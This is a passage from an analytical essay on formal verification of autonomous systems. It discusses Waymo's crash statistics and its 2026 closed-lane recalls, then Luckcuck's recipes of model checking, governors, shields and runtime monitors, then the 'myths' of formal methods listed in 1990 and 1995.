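Waymo's cars drove most of those 271 million miles on earlier software releases. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases, arguing that splitting them up would weaken the statistics and that recent miles make up most of the total. Pooling is reasonable for judging the service as a whole, but it provides less evidence about the latest release. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, and that testing can build confidence in a fix only if the new version runs for a long time.

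How serious this is depends on the kind of failure. Waymo drives millions of miles a week, so a new release that injured people as often as human drivers do would stand out quickly. A rise in deaths would take much longer to detect. At five million miles a week, driving the 275 million miles would take more than a year, and the company would probably have changed the software again by then. A model checker or a simulator can repeat all its checks after every update.

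New roads raise a similar difficulty. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets because the company has driven too few freeway miles, and none of the five areas gets much snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also note that the cars drive only on roads with a detailed map. A low injury rate in Phoenix is some evidence about how the same software would do in a snowy city, but no formula predicts the injury rate there from the rate in Phoenix.

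A crash record like Waymo's also comes too late to justify the decision to start, because a fleet can only build one up by carrying passengers among other road users. Waymo replies, citing another RAND study, that more people come to harm if society waits for a near-perfect car than if it deploys one that is slightly better than human drivers. Even if that is right, a regulator still needs some reason to believe beforehand that the car is slightly better. To show that a release is ready, Waymo relies not on its crash statistics but on a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It describes the crash record as a check made afterwards.

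Premise 2 therefore needs rewording. Testing and experience can establish that a fleet has a low rate of common harms in familiar conditions, but they cannot establish, before deployment or soon after an update, that severe failures are rare enough. They also provide little evidence about situations the fleet has rarely encountered.

### The closed freeway lanes

In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's robotaxis from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the department said three of the cars had driven into restricted construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions. Another had tried to get past a highway patrol car during a traffic break, in which an officer holds back the traffic behind.

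Days later Waymo filed two recalls with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over intersections where a person directs traffic. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles and describes the second fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, counts 11 entries into closed lanes and notes that the filing contained no final fix. Waymo said the closed-lane problem had caused no reported collisions or injuries.

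Waymo had already recalled nearly 4,000 of its cars for a very similar problem in June 2026, after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Even after that recall, the cars could still end up in closed lanes.

All of this is consistent with the 82% figure, because Waymo's comparison excludes freeways and an entry into a closed lane that hurts nobody doesn't count as a crash anywhere. But a car travelling at freeway speed through a site where people are working on foot is dangerous, and a crash rate doesn't reflect that danger until the car hits someone.

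Could a formal rule have covered these events? What follows is analysis, not the finding of any investigation. The rule itself is easy to write:

□(closed(lane) ⟹ ¬enter(lane))

In words, the car never enters a closed lane. A second rule could require a car in a closed lane to leave it or stop safely within a fixed number of seconds. A third could require a car stopped by an officer to stay stopped until the officer waves it on. Whether such rules would have helped depends on which part of the software failed.

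Suppose the car detected that the lane was closed but its planner directed it to enter anyway, perhaps because another rule about following the route took priority. Formal methods handle this kind of fault well. A model checker could have found the conflict at design time, without any road testing, and a runtime monitor could have blocked the manoeuvre.

If instead the cameras and the learned component behind them had not recognised the cones as a closure, the planner would have received "open" as its input, and entering the lane would have satisfied the rule as the planner applied it. A proof about the planner would have remained valid while the car drove into the construction site. Engineers could reduce this risk by writing the rule in terms of simpler things, such as cones across the lane or a lit arrow board, but the car would still have to detect them.

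Another possibility is that nobody had written a rule for traffic breaks. A planner with only ordinary overtaking rules would treat a patrol car moving slowly with empty road ahead of it as a slow vehicle to pass. Formal verification would not have caught the omission. Writing the specification might have prompted somebody to ask which vehicles a car must never overtake, but so might a good scenario test or a conversation with a highway patrol officer.

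## Which parts of an autonomous system can be verified

Whether formal methods could have kept Waymo's cars out of closed lanes depends on which part of the software failed. So we have to test premise 4 one part at a time. That premise is that engineers can model some safety-relevant parts of these systems faithfully and at acceptable cost. Luckcuck offers five recipes, which cover a system's high-level decisions, its learned components, the claims in its safety documents, its missions, and the limits on where it may go.

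### High-level decisions

Luckcuck recommends that the software for high-level decisions, such as when to take off or turn back, consist of explicit rules that a model checker can examine. One way to write such rules is as a belief-desire-intention agent, a program that keeps track of what are metaphorically called beliefs (what it has recorded about its surroundings), desires (the goals it is meant to achieve) and intentions (the steps it is carrying out to achieve them).

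The agent follows plans, each with a triggering event, a condition on the agent's beliefs or goals, and a list of steps. In one plan for an unmanned aircraft, the event is a report that an object is approaching head-on, and the condition is that the agent believes the aircraft is in normal flight. The agent then deletes that belief, sets its direction to "right" and adds the belief that it is taking emergency action.

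Human pilots have to follow the UK's Rules of the Air. Webster, Fisher and colleagues (2011), in *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, checked whether an agent that replaces the pilot would follow them too. Their agent had 44 plans, and they chose three rules:

- When two aircraft approach head-on and might collide, each must turn right.
- Near an aerodrome, an aircraft must make all turns to the left unless told otherwise.
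- An aircraft must not taxi without permission.

The first two rules conflict if an aircraft meets another one head-on near an aerodrome. Webster and colleagues gave priority to avoiding the collision. In one version of the model, they wrote the exception into the formula for left turns:

□((change heading ∧ near aerodrome ∧ ¬object approaching ∧ ¬told otherwise) ⟹ ¬turn right)

The agent satisfied all three properties. The researchers then removed the priority to test whether the check would catch a typical programming mistake. The model checker found the resulting fault, in which the aircraft would start turning right to avoid an object and then turn left to correct its course.

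Webster and colleagues also made the agent behave more like an experienced pilot. If an oncoming aircraft drops its left wing, it is probably about to turn left, and turning right would make a collision more likely. The improved agent turns left instead, which breaks the official rule as written, so they had to change the property too. The model checker confirmed that the agent satisfied the new property, but only people could judge that the new property was better than the official rule.

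Webster, Cameron and colleagues (2014), in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, extended the check to 23 properties. Some came from the Rules of the Air, and many of the others came from interviews with experts about good airmanship, such as checking the fuel before taxiing. One formula is

□(B intruder ⟹ ◇B emergency avoidance)

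where B means "the agent believes". In words, whenever the agent believes that another aircraft is on a collision course, it eventually believes that it has begun an emergency manoeuvre. Webster and colleagues use this single formula for three different rules about collisions.

The formula doesn't mention where either aircraft actually is. If a faulty sensor never reports the intruder, the agent satisfies the property even if it flies into the other aircraft. "Eventually" also sets no deadline. Webster and colleagues explicitly assume that the sensors are always accurate, that the route planner finds a way around the intruder, and that the flight controls follow the route.

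Their most useful result was finding a bug in the agent's program. The agent asks for the fuel level at three points in a flight and should delete each reading after using it, but the program deleted only two. An agent with two fuel readings, one of them out of date, might approve a route that it doesn't have enough fuel to fly. The model checker found the fault in under six minutes. After the correction, it took almost two hours to confirm the property. The checker recorded only 365 states, but to reach them it had to run the agent's actual program, which took about 1.7 billion instructions. Checking simpler models in the 2011 study had taken milliseconds.

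Simulated flights had not revealed the bug because the aircraft always had plenty of fuel. This is evidence for formal methods, but perhaps for a lighter kind than model checking. The agent failed to delete the reading it took before taxiing. Every mission begins with taxiing, so the stray reading was probably there in the simulated flights too, but nobody was looking for it. A monitor that checked for leftover readings at the end of each flight would probably have found the bug without an exhaustive search, as long as somebody had written down the property.

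Another rule requires aircraft to stay at least 500 feet apart, which a model without positions cannot represent. Webster and colleagues therefore added a simple physical model in which an intruder flies straight at the aircraft. They checked every sensor range from 16,700 to 20,000 feet in steps of one metre, and the aircraft always stayed at least 500 feet from the intruder. But at a sensor range of 20,000 feet, the closest approach was 1,129 feet in the model and 820 feet in a detailed flight simulator. This was partly because the aircraft in the model changed direction instantly. With a realistic rate of turn, the closest approach in the model fell to 929 feet, and the 500-foot property still held. The remaining error of 109 feet is harmless when the aircraft pass more than 800 feet apart, but it could matter if the sensor detected the intruder much later.

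Adding physical detail also made the check narrower. In the simpler model, the sensor could report an intruder at any moment, so the model checker covered every sequence of reports the agent might receive. In the detailed model, it covered one head-on encounter, repeated for about a thousand sensor ranges.

The Rules of the Air are about 15,000 words long, and *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) describes formalising all the rules as impractical. Some depend on ideas such as likelihood or another pilot's intentions. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) calls this type of analysis "necessary, though not sufficient" for broader confidence in autonomous aircraft.

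### Learned components and governors

An agent's decisions depend on the quality of its information, and in a driverless car much of that information comes from learned components. Some researchers try to verify neural networks directly. Luckcuck's recipe instead leaves the learned component as it is and pairs it with a governor, which is simpler software that keeps the component's output within set limits.

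Luckcuck gives the example of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across the road. A classifier that can tell pedestrians from bicycles may never have been trained on the two together, so it may switch back and forth between the two labels. The governor makes the car slow down and prepare to stop if the classifier's output has not stabilized on one label within a set time.

Suppose the classifier produces ten labels a second, three identical labels in a row count as settled, and the time limit is half a second. The sequence "pedestrian, bicycle, pedestrian, bicycle, pedestrian" never settles, so the car begins to slow after the fifth label. At 50 km/h, it has travelled about 7 metres by then. A lower time limit would shorten that distance, but the car would brake more often for objects that the classifier was about to identify correctly.

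This rule doesn't require anyone to define a pedestrian, so engineers can verify the governor even though they cannot specify the classifier. But the governor would do nothing about a classifier that wrongly reported "bicycle" every time or missed the object entirely.

A governor also has to be able to intervene. Luckcuck cites ROSMonitoring, a tool that can drop messages between programs in the Robot Operating System if the messages violate a formal specification. Dropping a message isn't always enough. If a governor dropped a suspicious "clear" message from the corridor rover's sensor, the buffer would still hold the previous value, and if that was also "clear", the rover would keep driving. The engineer also has to specify a safe default, such as stopping when no valid message arrives.

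### How a shield overrides an action

A shield is a governor that a tool generates from a safety property. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues built shields in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) for programs that learn by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In one example, the program controls the inlet valve of a hot-water tank and learns to save energy. The tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 1 litre a second flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds.

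Building the shield takes four steps:

1. The engineer writes the safety property in temporal logic, and a tool turns it into a small machine that keeps track of whether the system has violated it.
2. The engineer supplies a rough model of the surroundings, which here consists mainly of the possible flow rates.
3. The tool combines the two into a game. At each turn, the surroundings choose a water level that the flow rates allow, and the controller chooses whether the valve is open or closed. The controller loses if it ever violates the safety property.
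4. The tool finds all the states from which the controller can avoid losing forever, whatever the surroundings do. The shield permits an action only if it is certain to lead to another of these states.

The game for the tank has 602 states, and the tool produced the shield in less than a second. We can check the shield's main limits by hand. Opening the valve commits the controller to three seconds of inflow, which may add 6 litres, so the shield blocks opening it when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Closing the valve commits the controller to three seconds without inflow, which may drain 3 litres, so the shield blocks closing it when the tank holds less than 4 litres. A monitor that waited until the tank was full would act too late, because the valve might then have to stay open for another two seconds.

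A shield placed before the learning program gives it a list of safe actions to choose from. A shield can also be placed after the program, where it replaces any unsafe action the program chooses. This second arrangement also works for a program that has already finished learning, but the shield has to stay in place after training because the program may never learn to avoid unsafe actions by itself.

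Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in simulations of a robot on a grid, a car, a submarine game and the water tank. The shielded programs performed at least as well as the unshielded ones, and most learned faster. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of its training, while the shielded car never crashed.

These shields had very good information. In the submarine game, the learning program's only input was the screen, but the shield read the submarine's depth, oxygen and number of divers on board directly from the simulator. A real vehicle would have to get this information from its sensors, and perhaps from the same learned component the shield is supposed to control.

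The shield also depends on the model of the surroundings, because its specification counts as met whenever something happens that the model rules out. If a pipe burst and the tank lost 5 litres a second, the shield would still meet its specification but would no longer guarantee anything about the water level. The robot with the jammed PARK signal had the same problem.

### Safety claims checked during operation

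A system's safety documents contain claims about how it will behave, such as the distance it keeps from obstacles or the greatest force it applies. Luckcuck recommends turning these claims into runtime monitors. One of Luckcuck's examples is a laser cutter that may fire only while it points at a safe cutting zone. As a formula, this is

□(laser on ⟹ aimed at zone)

The monitor needs to store only two bits: whether the laser is on, and whether it is aimed inside the zone. It updates the first when the laser switches on or off and the second when the aim enters or leaves the zone. The claim is violated only when the laser is on and aimed outside the zone.

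The monitor only has to receive these events to report violations, but to prevent violations it must intercept commands before they take effect. It can block a "laser on" command while the laser points outside the zone. But if the laser is already on and the robot's arm starts to swing away, the monitor has to block the arm's movement or switch the laser off first, so enforcing a claim about the laser requires some control over the arm.

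Luckcuck had earlier formalised a whole safety subsystem from a design document and used the specification as a monitor. Luckcuck also checked the specification against the document's safety requirements, which also tested the subsystem's design.

The amount of memory, processor time and network bandwidth that monitoring uses depends on the property being monitored, and Luckcuck gives no figures for it. The laser monitor needs two bits and very little computation for each event, while checking that a robot revisits each of 1,000 valves within an hour requires 1,000 timers. Delay can be a bigger problem. If a monitor delayed each of the corridor rover's commands by one 50 ms step, the rover would need 1.47 m to stop from 2 m/s instead of 1.31 m.

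Predictive runtime verification can reduce the computing load of monitoring. It uses a specification of what the system might do next, and if a property is certain to hold for some time, the monitor can pause. The same kind of prediction can reveal a coming violation in time to prevent it.

*Plenty to FRET About* (2026) uses a hazard analysis to derive formal requirements for a robot that helps people get dressed. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) checks one component of an open-source system for driverless cars.

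Monitoring can also help before a system is in use. *Formal Analysis of a Fault-Tolerant Extension of the ROSACE Flight Controller* (2026) applies it to an autopilot that controls an aircraft's altitude, vertical speed and airspeed. A tool generates scenarios from a formal model and runs them in a simulator, and the researchers check the recorded flights against formal requirements. The method formally guarantees which scenarios the simulations covered, but it doesn't prove that the requirements hold in scenarios that nobody simulated.

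### Tasks and missions

A robot can carry out every task correctly and still fail in its mission, because the tasks don't fit together. Luckcuck's recipe for missions is to write down each task's needs and guarantees, called its precondition and postcondition. Suppose a robot has to inspect a weld on a storage tank:

| Task | Precondition | Postcondition |
|---|---|---|
| Drive to the tank | Arm folded | At the tank, arm folded |
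| Scan the weld | At the tank, arm extended | Scan saved, arm extended |
| Return to base | Arm folded | At base, arm folded |

The plan works only if each task's postcondition implies the next task's precondition. Here, the robot arrives with its arm folded, but scanning needs the arm extended. After the scan the arm is still extended, but it must be folded for the drive home. The engineer has to add one task that extends the arm and another that folds it. The engineer can do this check before anyone writes code.

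The check assumes that each task achieves its postcondition, but the arm might jam. Luckcuck therefore recommends specifying how each task can fail and what the robot should do if it does. These fallback tasks have preconditions too. For example, "return to base" requires a folded arm, so it would not work as a fallback if the arm jams while extended.

Some requirements concern the mission as a whole. For these, Luckcuck points to a catalogue of mission patterns that researchers compiled from the robotics literature, with each pattern written both in English and in temporal logic. A companion tool combines the patterns an engineer chooses into a specification. The patterns cover missions like these:

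- **Avoidance:** □¬C means that the robot never enters C.
- **Surveillance:** □◇A ∧ □◇B means that the robot keeps returning to both A and B.
- **A visit to A and then B:** ◇(A ∧ ◇B) means that the robot reaches A at some point and is in B then or later.

Even a short formula can allow more than the engineer intended. Suppose A is a clean room and B is a contaminated one. A robot that enters B, then A, then B again satisfies the third formula, although it has carried contamination into the clean room. To prevent this, the engineer has to add ¬B U A (U means "until"), which requires the robot to stay out of B until it has reached A.

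A mission property can also be too strict. Webster and colleagues verified that their aircraft's agent keeps the goal of completing its mission until it believes the mission is complete. Such an agent can never abandon a mission that has become impossible, and they acknowledge that it may be better to allow this.

Luckcuck's evidence for this recipe is mostly languages and tools, rather than faults found with them in real missions. Work on patterns is continuing, and a paper by Etumi, Taylor and Farrell in *Proceedings Seventh International Workshop on Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, Schwammberger and Xu, 2025) works towards a catalogue of requirement patterns for space robots.

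### Logical barriers

A wall around a robot's working area keeps the robot in, but the robot may hit it. A logical barrier is a limit in the software that stops the robot before it reaches the wall, which remains in case the software fails. Logical barriers can also forbid any other decision that a system could make but shouldn't, for safety, legal or ethical reasons.

The logical barrier usually has to be some distance inside the physical one, because robots need room to stop. The corridor rover, driving at 2 m/s in an open room, would have to start braking 1.47 m from the walls. In a 10 m by 10 m room, a fixed barrier at that distance would leave half the floor for normal driving. If the engineer limited the rover to 1 m/s, the distance would shrink to 0.49 m, and the rover could use 81% of the floor.

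The simulated car that Alshiekh and colleagues tested had a barrier of this kind. It drove around a block in an area 480 pixels wide, and its shield's only input was which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. At each step, the car moved 3 pixels and could turn by at most 7.5 degrees. Heading straight at a wall, it needed about 23 pixels to turn parallel to it, so the 60-pixel limit left plenty of room.

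A logical barrier keeps a robot from crossing a set limit, and engineers can build one in two ways. They can add a monitor that intercepts any command that would take the robot across the limit, or they can write the limit into the agent's rules and use a model checker to show that the agent never chooses to cross it. Even if the agent never chooses to cross the limit, the robot could slide across it on a wet floor, so Luckcuck recommends using both methods.

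Logical barriers depend on the robot's estimate of its position, so they have to allow for errors in that estimate. They are most useful where a physical barrier isn't possible, as with a drone that has to stay within a certain area. They can also make it acceptable to run field tests that would otherwise be too dangerous.

### Designing a system so that it can be verified

The recipes work much better if engineers plan for them from the start. Luckcuck advises putting high-level decisions in a form that people and tools can inspect, using as few hard-to-analyse components as possible, and giving those components no direct control over motors or brakes. Their output should first pass through something engineers can verify.

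Luckcuck's advice restricts the design. Someone has to write the agent's knowledge as rules, which takes work, and some problems are hard to express that way. The advice also excludes a car in which one neural network turns camera images directly into steering commands. A shield could relax this restriction by checking each command before the car carries it out, if it had reliable information about the road.

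Every added layer is also another component that can fail. Luckcuck points out that a governor written as ordinary software only shifts the burden of verification from the learned component to the governor. But the governor is likely to be simpler, and if engineers base it on a formal specification, they can verify that specification separately.

How much a shield reduces performance depends partly on how much the engineer knows about the surroundings. Alshiekh and colleagues proved that their shields block an action only if some behaviour allowed by the model of the surroundings could make a violation unavoidable. A vaguer model allows more behaviour, so the shield has to block more. If the engineer of the water tank knew only that the inflow was at most 5 litres a second, instead of 2, the shield would have to forbid opening the valve above 84 litres instead of 93. The experiments in which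 shielding did not reduce performance were small simulations, and at least for the robot on a grid, the model of the surroundings was exact.

Engineers can combine several approaches in one system. A driverless car, for example, could have a model-checked agent for its manoeuvres, a governor for its classifier and a monitor for its distance from other vehicles. Researchers increasingly combine formal approaches in this way. Azaiez and colleagues found combinations in 17% of the papers they surveyed, compared with 13% in the earlier survey by Luckcuck and colleagues.

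Reports from practice are harder to find. The 2025 workshop invited experience reports as well as research papers, but it accepted seven regular papers, two research previews and one vision paper. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), the report of a related workshop, notes that this research community often lacks detailed "industry-scale use cases". The examples behind the five recipes support premise 4 for rule-based decisions, simple limits and mission plans, but most come from prototypes and simulations, so they don't show whether the same checks would remain feasible for a vehicle like Waymo's.

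## The fourteen myths listed in 1990 and 1995

Engineers doubted that formal methods were practical long before anyone tried them on driverless cars. Two articles in *IEEE Software* listed these doubts, along with a few exaggerated hopes, as myths.

Anthony Hall published the first list in *Seven Myths of Formal Methods* (1990). He was a principal consultant at Praxis, a British software company that used formal methods in commercial work. His main example was a set of tools that Praxis built for teams of software designers. Praxis wrote the specification, which was about 340 pages long, in Z, a notation that uses set theory and logic, and added comments in English. The programmers then wrote about 58,000 lines of code without proving anything about it.

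Jonathan Bowen and Michael Hinchey, researchers at Oxford and Cambridge, added the second list in *Seven More Myths of Formal Methods* (1995). They drew mostly on published accounts of industrial projects.

| | Myth | Tendency | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Formal methods guarantee perfect software | Oversells | Proofs can contain mistakes, and the real world is not a formal system |
| 2 | They are all about proving programs correct | Dismisses | They are mainly about specifications |
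| 3 | Only safety-critical systems benefit | Dismisses | A formal specification helps with any system |
| 4 | They require highly trained mathematicians | Dismisses | The mathematics of specification is easy |
| 5 | They increase the cost of development | Dismisses | Writing a formal specification reduces it |
| 6 | Clients and users cannot accept them | Dismisses | They help clients understand what they are buying |
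| 7 | Nobody uses them on real, large-scale software | Dismisses | Several companies use them daily |
| 8 | They delay development | Dismisses | Projects ran late because people had too little experience to estimate the time |
| 9 | They lack tools | Dismisses | Many tools exist, and better ones are coming |
| 10 | They replace traditional engineering methods | Oversells | Engineers should combine the two |
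| 11 | They apply only to software | Dismisses | Hardware designers use them too |
| 12 | They are unnecessary | Dismisses | Some standards demand them |
| 13 | They have no support | Dismisses | There are courses, journals and mailing lists |
| 14 | Their advocates always use them | Oversells | Advocates use other approaches where those work better |

Hall considered the belief that formal methods can guarantee perfect software the most important myth, because anyone who holds it can conclude from a single fault that formal methods do not work. But most of the beliefs on the two lists are reasons not to use formal methods.

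### Specification without proof

Hall replied to the belief that formal methods are all about proving programs by arguing that most of their value comes earlier, when people write the specification. A simplified part of the Praxis specification shows why. The tools kept track of documents and of the tasks that produced them. Each document came from exactly one task, and each task produced at least one document. In Z, a function called outputTask links every document to its task, under two conditions:

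dom outputTask = documents

ran outputTask = tasks

Here "dom" means all the documents that the function covers, and "ran" means all the tasks that it points to. Suppose task t₁ produced documents d₁ and d₂, while task t₂ produced only d₃:

outputTask = {d₁ ↦ t₁, d₂ ↦ t₁, d₃ ↦ t₂}

If a user deletes d₃, the last pair disappears. The function no longer maps any document to t₂, so by the second condition t₂ is no longer a task. Deleting a task's only document therefore deletes the task as well. Users would notice this, so somebody should decide whether they want it. Hall thought that an informal specification would probably have left the decision to a programmer.

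The reply still holds in 2026. Amazon engineers wrote, in a passage that Brooker (2024) quoted in a conference talk, that a formal language had perhaps been most useful to them for documenting their designs precisely. Researchers on autonomous systems also do much more than prove programs correct, and they use theorem proving far less than model checking.

But the reply also weakens what advocates can promise, because the argument for formal methods depends on covering every case of a model, and only a check can do that. A specification that nobody checks may improve people's thinking, as in the Praxis example, but it doesn't cover any cases.

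### Beyond critical systems and beyond software

Hall used Praxis's design tools as a counterexample to the belief that only safety-critical systems benefit from formal methods, since a fault in the tools would not have endangered anyone. Hall recommended formal methods wherever failure is expensive, for instance in software that a company copies many times or builds into hardware. That would include almost any serious software, which is a broad conclusion to support with a handful of projects.

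Better evidence came from Amazon. In *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (2015), Newcombe, Rath and colleagues reported that engineers had used TLA+, a specification language created by Leslie Lamport, on ten large systems. They said that on each system TLA+ either found subtle bugs that the engineers were sure they would otherwise have missed or gave them the confidence to make the system faster. Newcombe and colleagues were also describing their own work, but their employer sold cloud computing, not formal methods.

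A narrower version of the belief is still reasonable. Hall thought a formal development with a proof of every step was probably too expensive for all but the most critical applications. By 2025 many teams at Amazon used formal methods of some kind. But in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, Brooker and Desai still recommend proof mainly where a mistake would be serious, such as in code that decides who may access what. Many autonomous systems are critical enough to justify that expense.

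The belief that formal methods apply only to software was already wrong in 1990. Hall listed three kinds of hardware that engineers had specified in Z, including a range of oscilloscopes. Bowen and Hinchey added the FM9001, a microprocessor verified with a theorem prover down to its logic gates and their connections.

Amey (2004), in *Dear Sir, Yours faithfully*, describes a communications chip that a Bell Labs team in Spain thought was almost finished after extensive simulation. Colleagues offered to run a model checker on it and very quickly found an error that would probably have lost transmissions. Tech Design Forums has published a similar list of myths for chip engineers, *Ten myths of formal verification debunked*.

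Proofs about ground robots take formal methods further from software, because they concern how a machine moves. But a given notation can't express every physical requirement. Amey describes a system that tells a ship's crew whether a helicopter manoeuvre is safe. It had to keep working while somebody replaced its circuit boards, and the engineers could not express that requirement in Z. A few problems of this kind came up late in the project, some during acceptance testing.

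### How hard the mathematics is

Hall estimated that people with a mathematical background could learn the necessary set theory and logic in a day, and that even the "innumerate" would need less than a week. A course in Z took another week or two, and ten days of an expert's time might then be enough to support a project. Hall thought the hard part was deciding what to include in the model, which is a problem when writing a specification in any language.

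Amazon's early experience agreed with this. Newcombe and colleagues reported that engineers at every level had learned TLA+ from scratch and got useful results within two to three weeks. Ten years later, Marc Brooker, who had co-written that account, wrote with Desai that many engineers had struggled to learn it. Both accounts may be accurate if the first learners were unusually keen, and some taught themselves on evenings and weekends.

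Amazon responded by offering a less mathematical language called P, in which an engineer describes a design as a set of state machines that send each other messages. The corridor rover's sensor and controller would be two such machines. Amazon's programmers already thought about their systems this way, and its teams have since used P on several of the company's main storage and database products.

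Gleirscher and Marmsoler (2018), in *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering*, surveyed 216 practitioners and researchers, who ranked skills and education as the second-toughest obstacle to using formal methods, after handling large systems. Respondents generally found formal methods useful but hard to use. Gleirscher and Marmsoler recruited them through specialist channels, so a typical group of engineers might well have been less positive.

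People can also learn the symbols without learning to reason with them. Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot (1996), in *Seven lesser known myths of formal methods*, tested whether people make the same mistakes in formal notation as in ordinary language. According to Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, this line of research found that computer scientists trained in Z often fell back on everyday reasoning. Short courses helped them read specifications but not interpret them correctly, and years of experience predicted accuracy better. If so, Hall's two or three weeks of training are enough to start writing specifications but not to judge them reliably.

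Hall accepted that proof needed much more mathematical skill and doubted that machines would help. Hall was wrong about machines, since a theorem prover carried out most steps of the ground-robot proofs automatically.

### Whether clients can read a specification

A client who cannot understand a specification cannot tell whether it describes the right system. Hall agreed that few clients could read pages of Z, and said developers should always explain the specification in plain language. They can also show the client some of its consequences, such as "No version stored on the project machine is ever changed", or "animate" it by running it as a rough prototype.

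Amey adds the example of TCAS II, a system that prevents collisions between aircraft. Its official specification is formal. An industry group tried to write an English version in parallel but gave up because the system was too complex. Amey reports that reviewers and programmers who were not experts in the notation could use the formal version.

The experiments are much less encouraging. Siu and colleagues asked 62 people to judge specifications for robots playing capture the flag on a grid. The specifications were written in signal temporal logic, which can include numerical limits and deadlines. For each one, participants had to say whether it was valid, meaning that every plan satisfying it would win the game, whether some of those plans would lose, or whether no plan could satisfy it. On average they were right 45% of the time. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid"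 every time would have been right about 50% of the time.

Participants did well on valid specifications and badly on those that allowed the robots to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. The same mistake is easy to make with the clean-room mission, because its formula looks right until somebody thinks of a robot that visits the contaminated room first.

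Translating the formulas into English made no significant difference to accuracy, which casts some doubt on Hall's first remedy. However, the translation only replaced symbols with words, whereas Hall wanted an explanation of what the specification means and why. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat better, but they were just as confident when wrong as when right. A later experiment in *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) found an average accuracy of 65%. Active learning, a standard teaching technique, made no significant difference, with or without feedback.

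These participants were new to the task and worked without tools, so the results don't show how well an experienced safety engineer would do. But they are a reason not to assume a specification is right just because the client has read it and agreed to it. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers that called formal specifications understandable to people, but none had tested this on anyone other than its own authors.

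Hall's other two remedies look more promising, because people may find it easier to judge a particular behaviour than a formula. *SPECOLA* (2026) presents a tool that scores simulated robot runs by the margin by which they meet a formal specification, so researchers can pick the interesting ones to watch out of hundreds. A model checker's counterexample can also give people a particular behaviour to judge.

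Language models can now write formal specifications, so people more urgently need to be able to check them. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) uses models to turn ordinary prose into formulas, and acknowledges that untrained people cannot easily tell whether a formula means what they intended. It therefore asks the model to explain which part of the requirement each part of the formula expresses.

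In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students gave a language model's specifications for existing programs about the same ratings as the reference versions. But the ratings were opinions, which can be mistaken, as when participants in the capture-the-flag experiment felt confident about wrong answers.

### Tools and teaching

Hall wrote in 1990 that proof tools were "in a very primitive state", so the complaint about tools had some basis then. Five years later, Bowen and Hinchey named more than a dozen tools, including several theorem provers and programs that check a Z specification for basic errors. They expected integrated packages to support a project from specification to finished code, but admitted that these did not yet exist.

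Developers of autonomous systems can use FRET to write requirements, KeYmaera X to prove properties of moving robots, and ROSMonitoring to check messages as a robot runs, so the claim that there are no tools is not credible in 2026. The better complaint is that many tools are unpleasant to use. Brooker and Desai write that many "remain academic in nature and lack user-friendly interfaces". In Gleirscher and Marmsoler's survey, weak tools were the main obstacle for people who planned to use formal methods less in future.

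Bowen and Hinchey argued that formal methods had support, pointing to journals, conferences, commercial courses and an online newsgroup about Z with some 30,000 regular readers. Most British computer science degrees taught formal methods, though American ones seldom did. Specialists are still well supported, and those who work on autonomous systems have had their own workshop series for several years. But the belief that formal methods lack support is largely right about most engineers' education. Brooker and Desai complain that universities rarely teach even basic formal reasoning, so graduates of top institutions arrive at Amazon without it.

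### Formal methods alongside ordinary engineering

Bowen and Hinchey were unusually critical of their own side when they answered the belief that formal methods replace traditional ones. They pointed out that many formal methods are hardly methods, because they provide a notation and rules of proof but little guidance on running a project. Many also assume that a team will finish the specification before starting the design, although in practice developers keep revising the specification. Traditional methods are better for finding out what clients want, but formal methods can better show whether the resulting requirements contradict each other.

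They therefore recommended combining formal and traditional methods, though they could cite few realistic projects that had integrated them closely. In one project, British Aerospace had a traditional team and a formal methods team developing the same system in parallel, but did not allow them to talk to each other.

Engineers now combine the approaches much more closely. In *Realising the Benefits of Formal Methods*, Hall later recommended deriving test cases from the formal specification. Amazon uses its specifications to decide whether a test has passed, and one of its tools compares the logs of running systems with the behaviour the specification allows. However, proof can replace some testing. Amey argues that engineers who use strong notations and proof can stop testing each unit of a program separately, because on the helicopter project proof found more errors per hour of work than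 unit testing did.

Advocates don't use formal methods for everything. Bowen and Hinchey gave user interfaces as an example, because whether a screen looks and feels right is a matter of taste. Praxis used prototypes for the user interfaces of its design tools. IBM applied formal methods to only about a tenth of the code in CICS, a large transaction-processing system that advocates often cited as a success. Bowen and Hinchey also admitted that, as far as they knew, developers had hardly ever used formal methods to build formal-methods tools.

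This is still true of experienced users. Newcombe and colleagues could not use TLA+ to predict a common kind of failure in which a brief slowdown makes customers' computers repeat their requests, which slows the system further. Amazon increasingly uses simulation to study such failures.

### Were they myths?

Most of the fourteen beliefs had not been shown to be false, although calling them myths suggests that they had. Hall acknowledged little published evidence on either side. Gleirscher and Marmsoler classify the support for Hall's article as opinion and experience, and describe strong evidence on the usefulness of formal methods in general as scarce and largely anecdotal.

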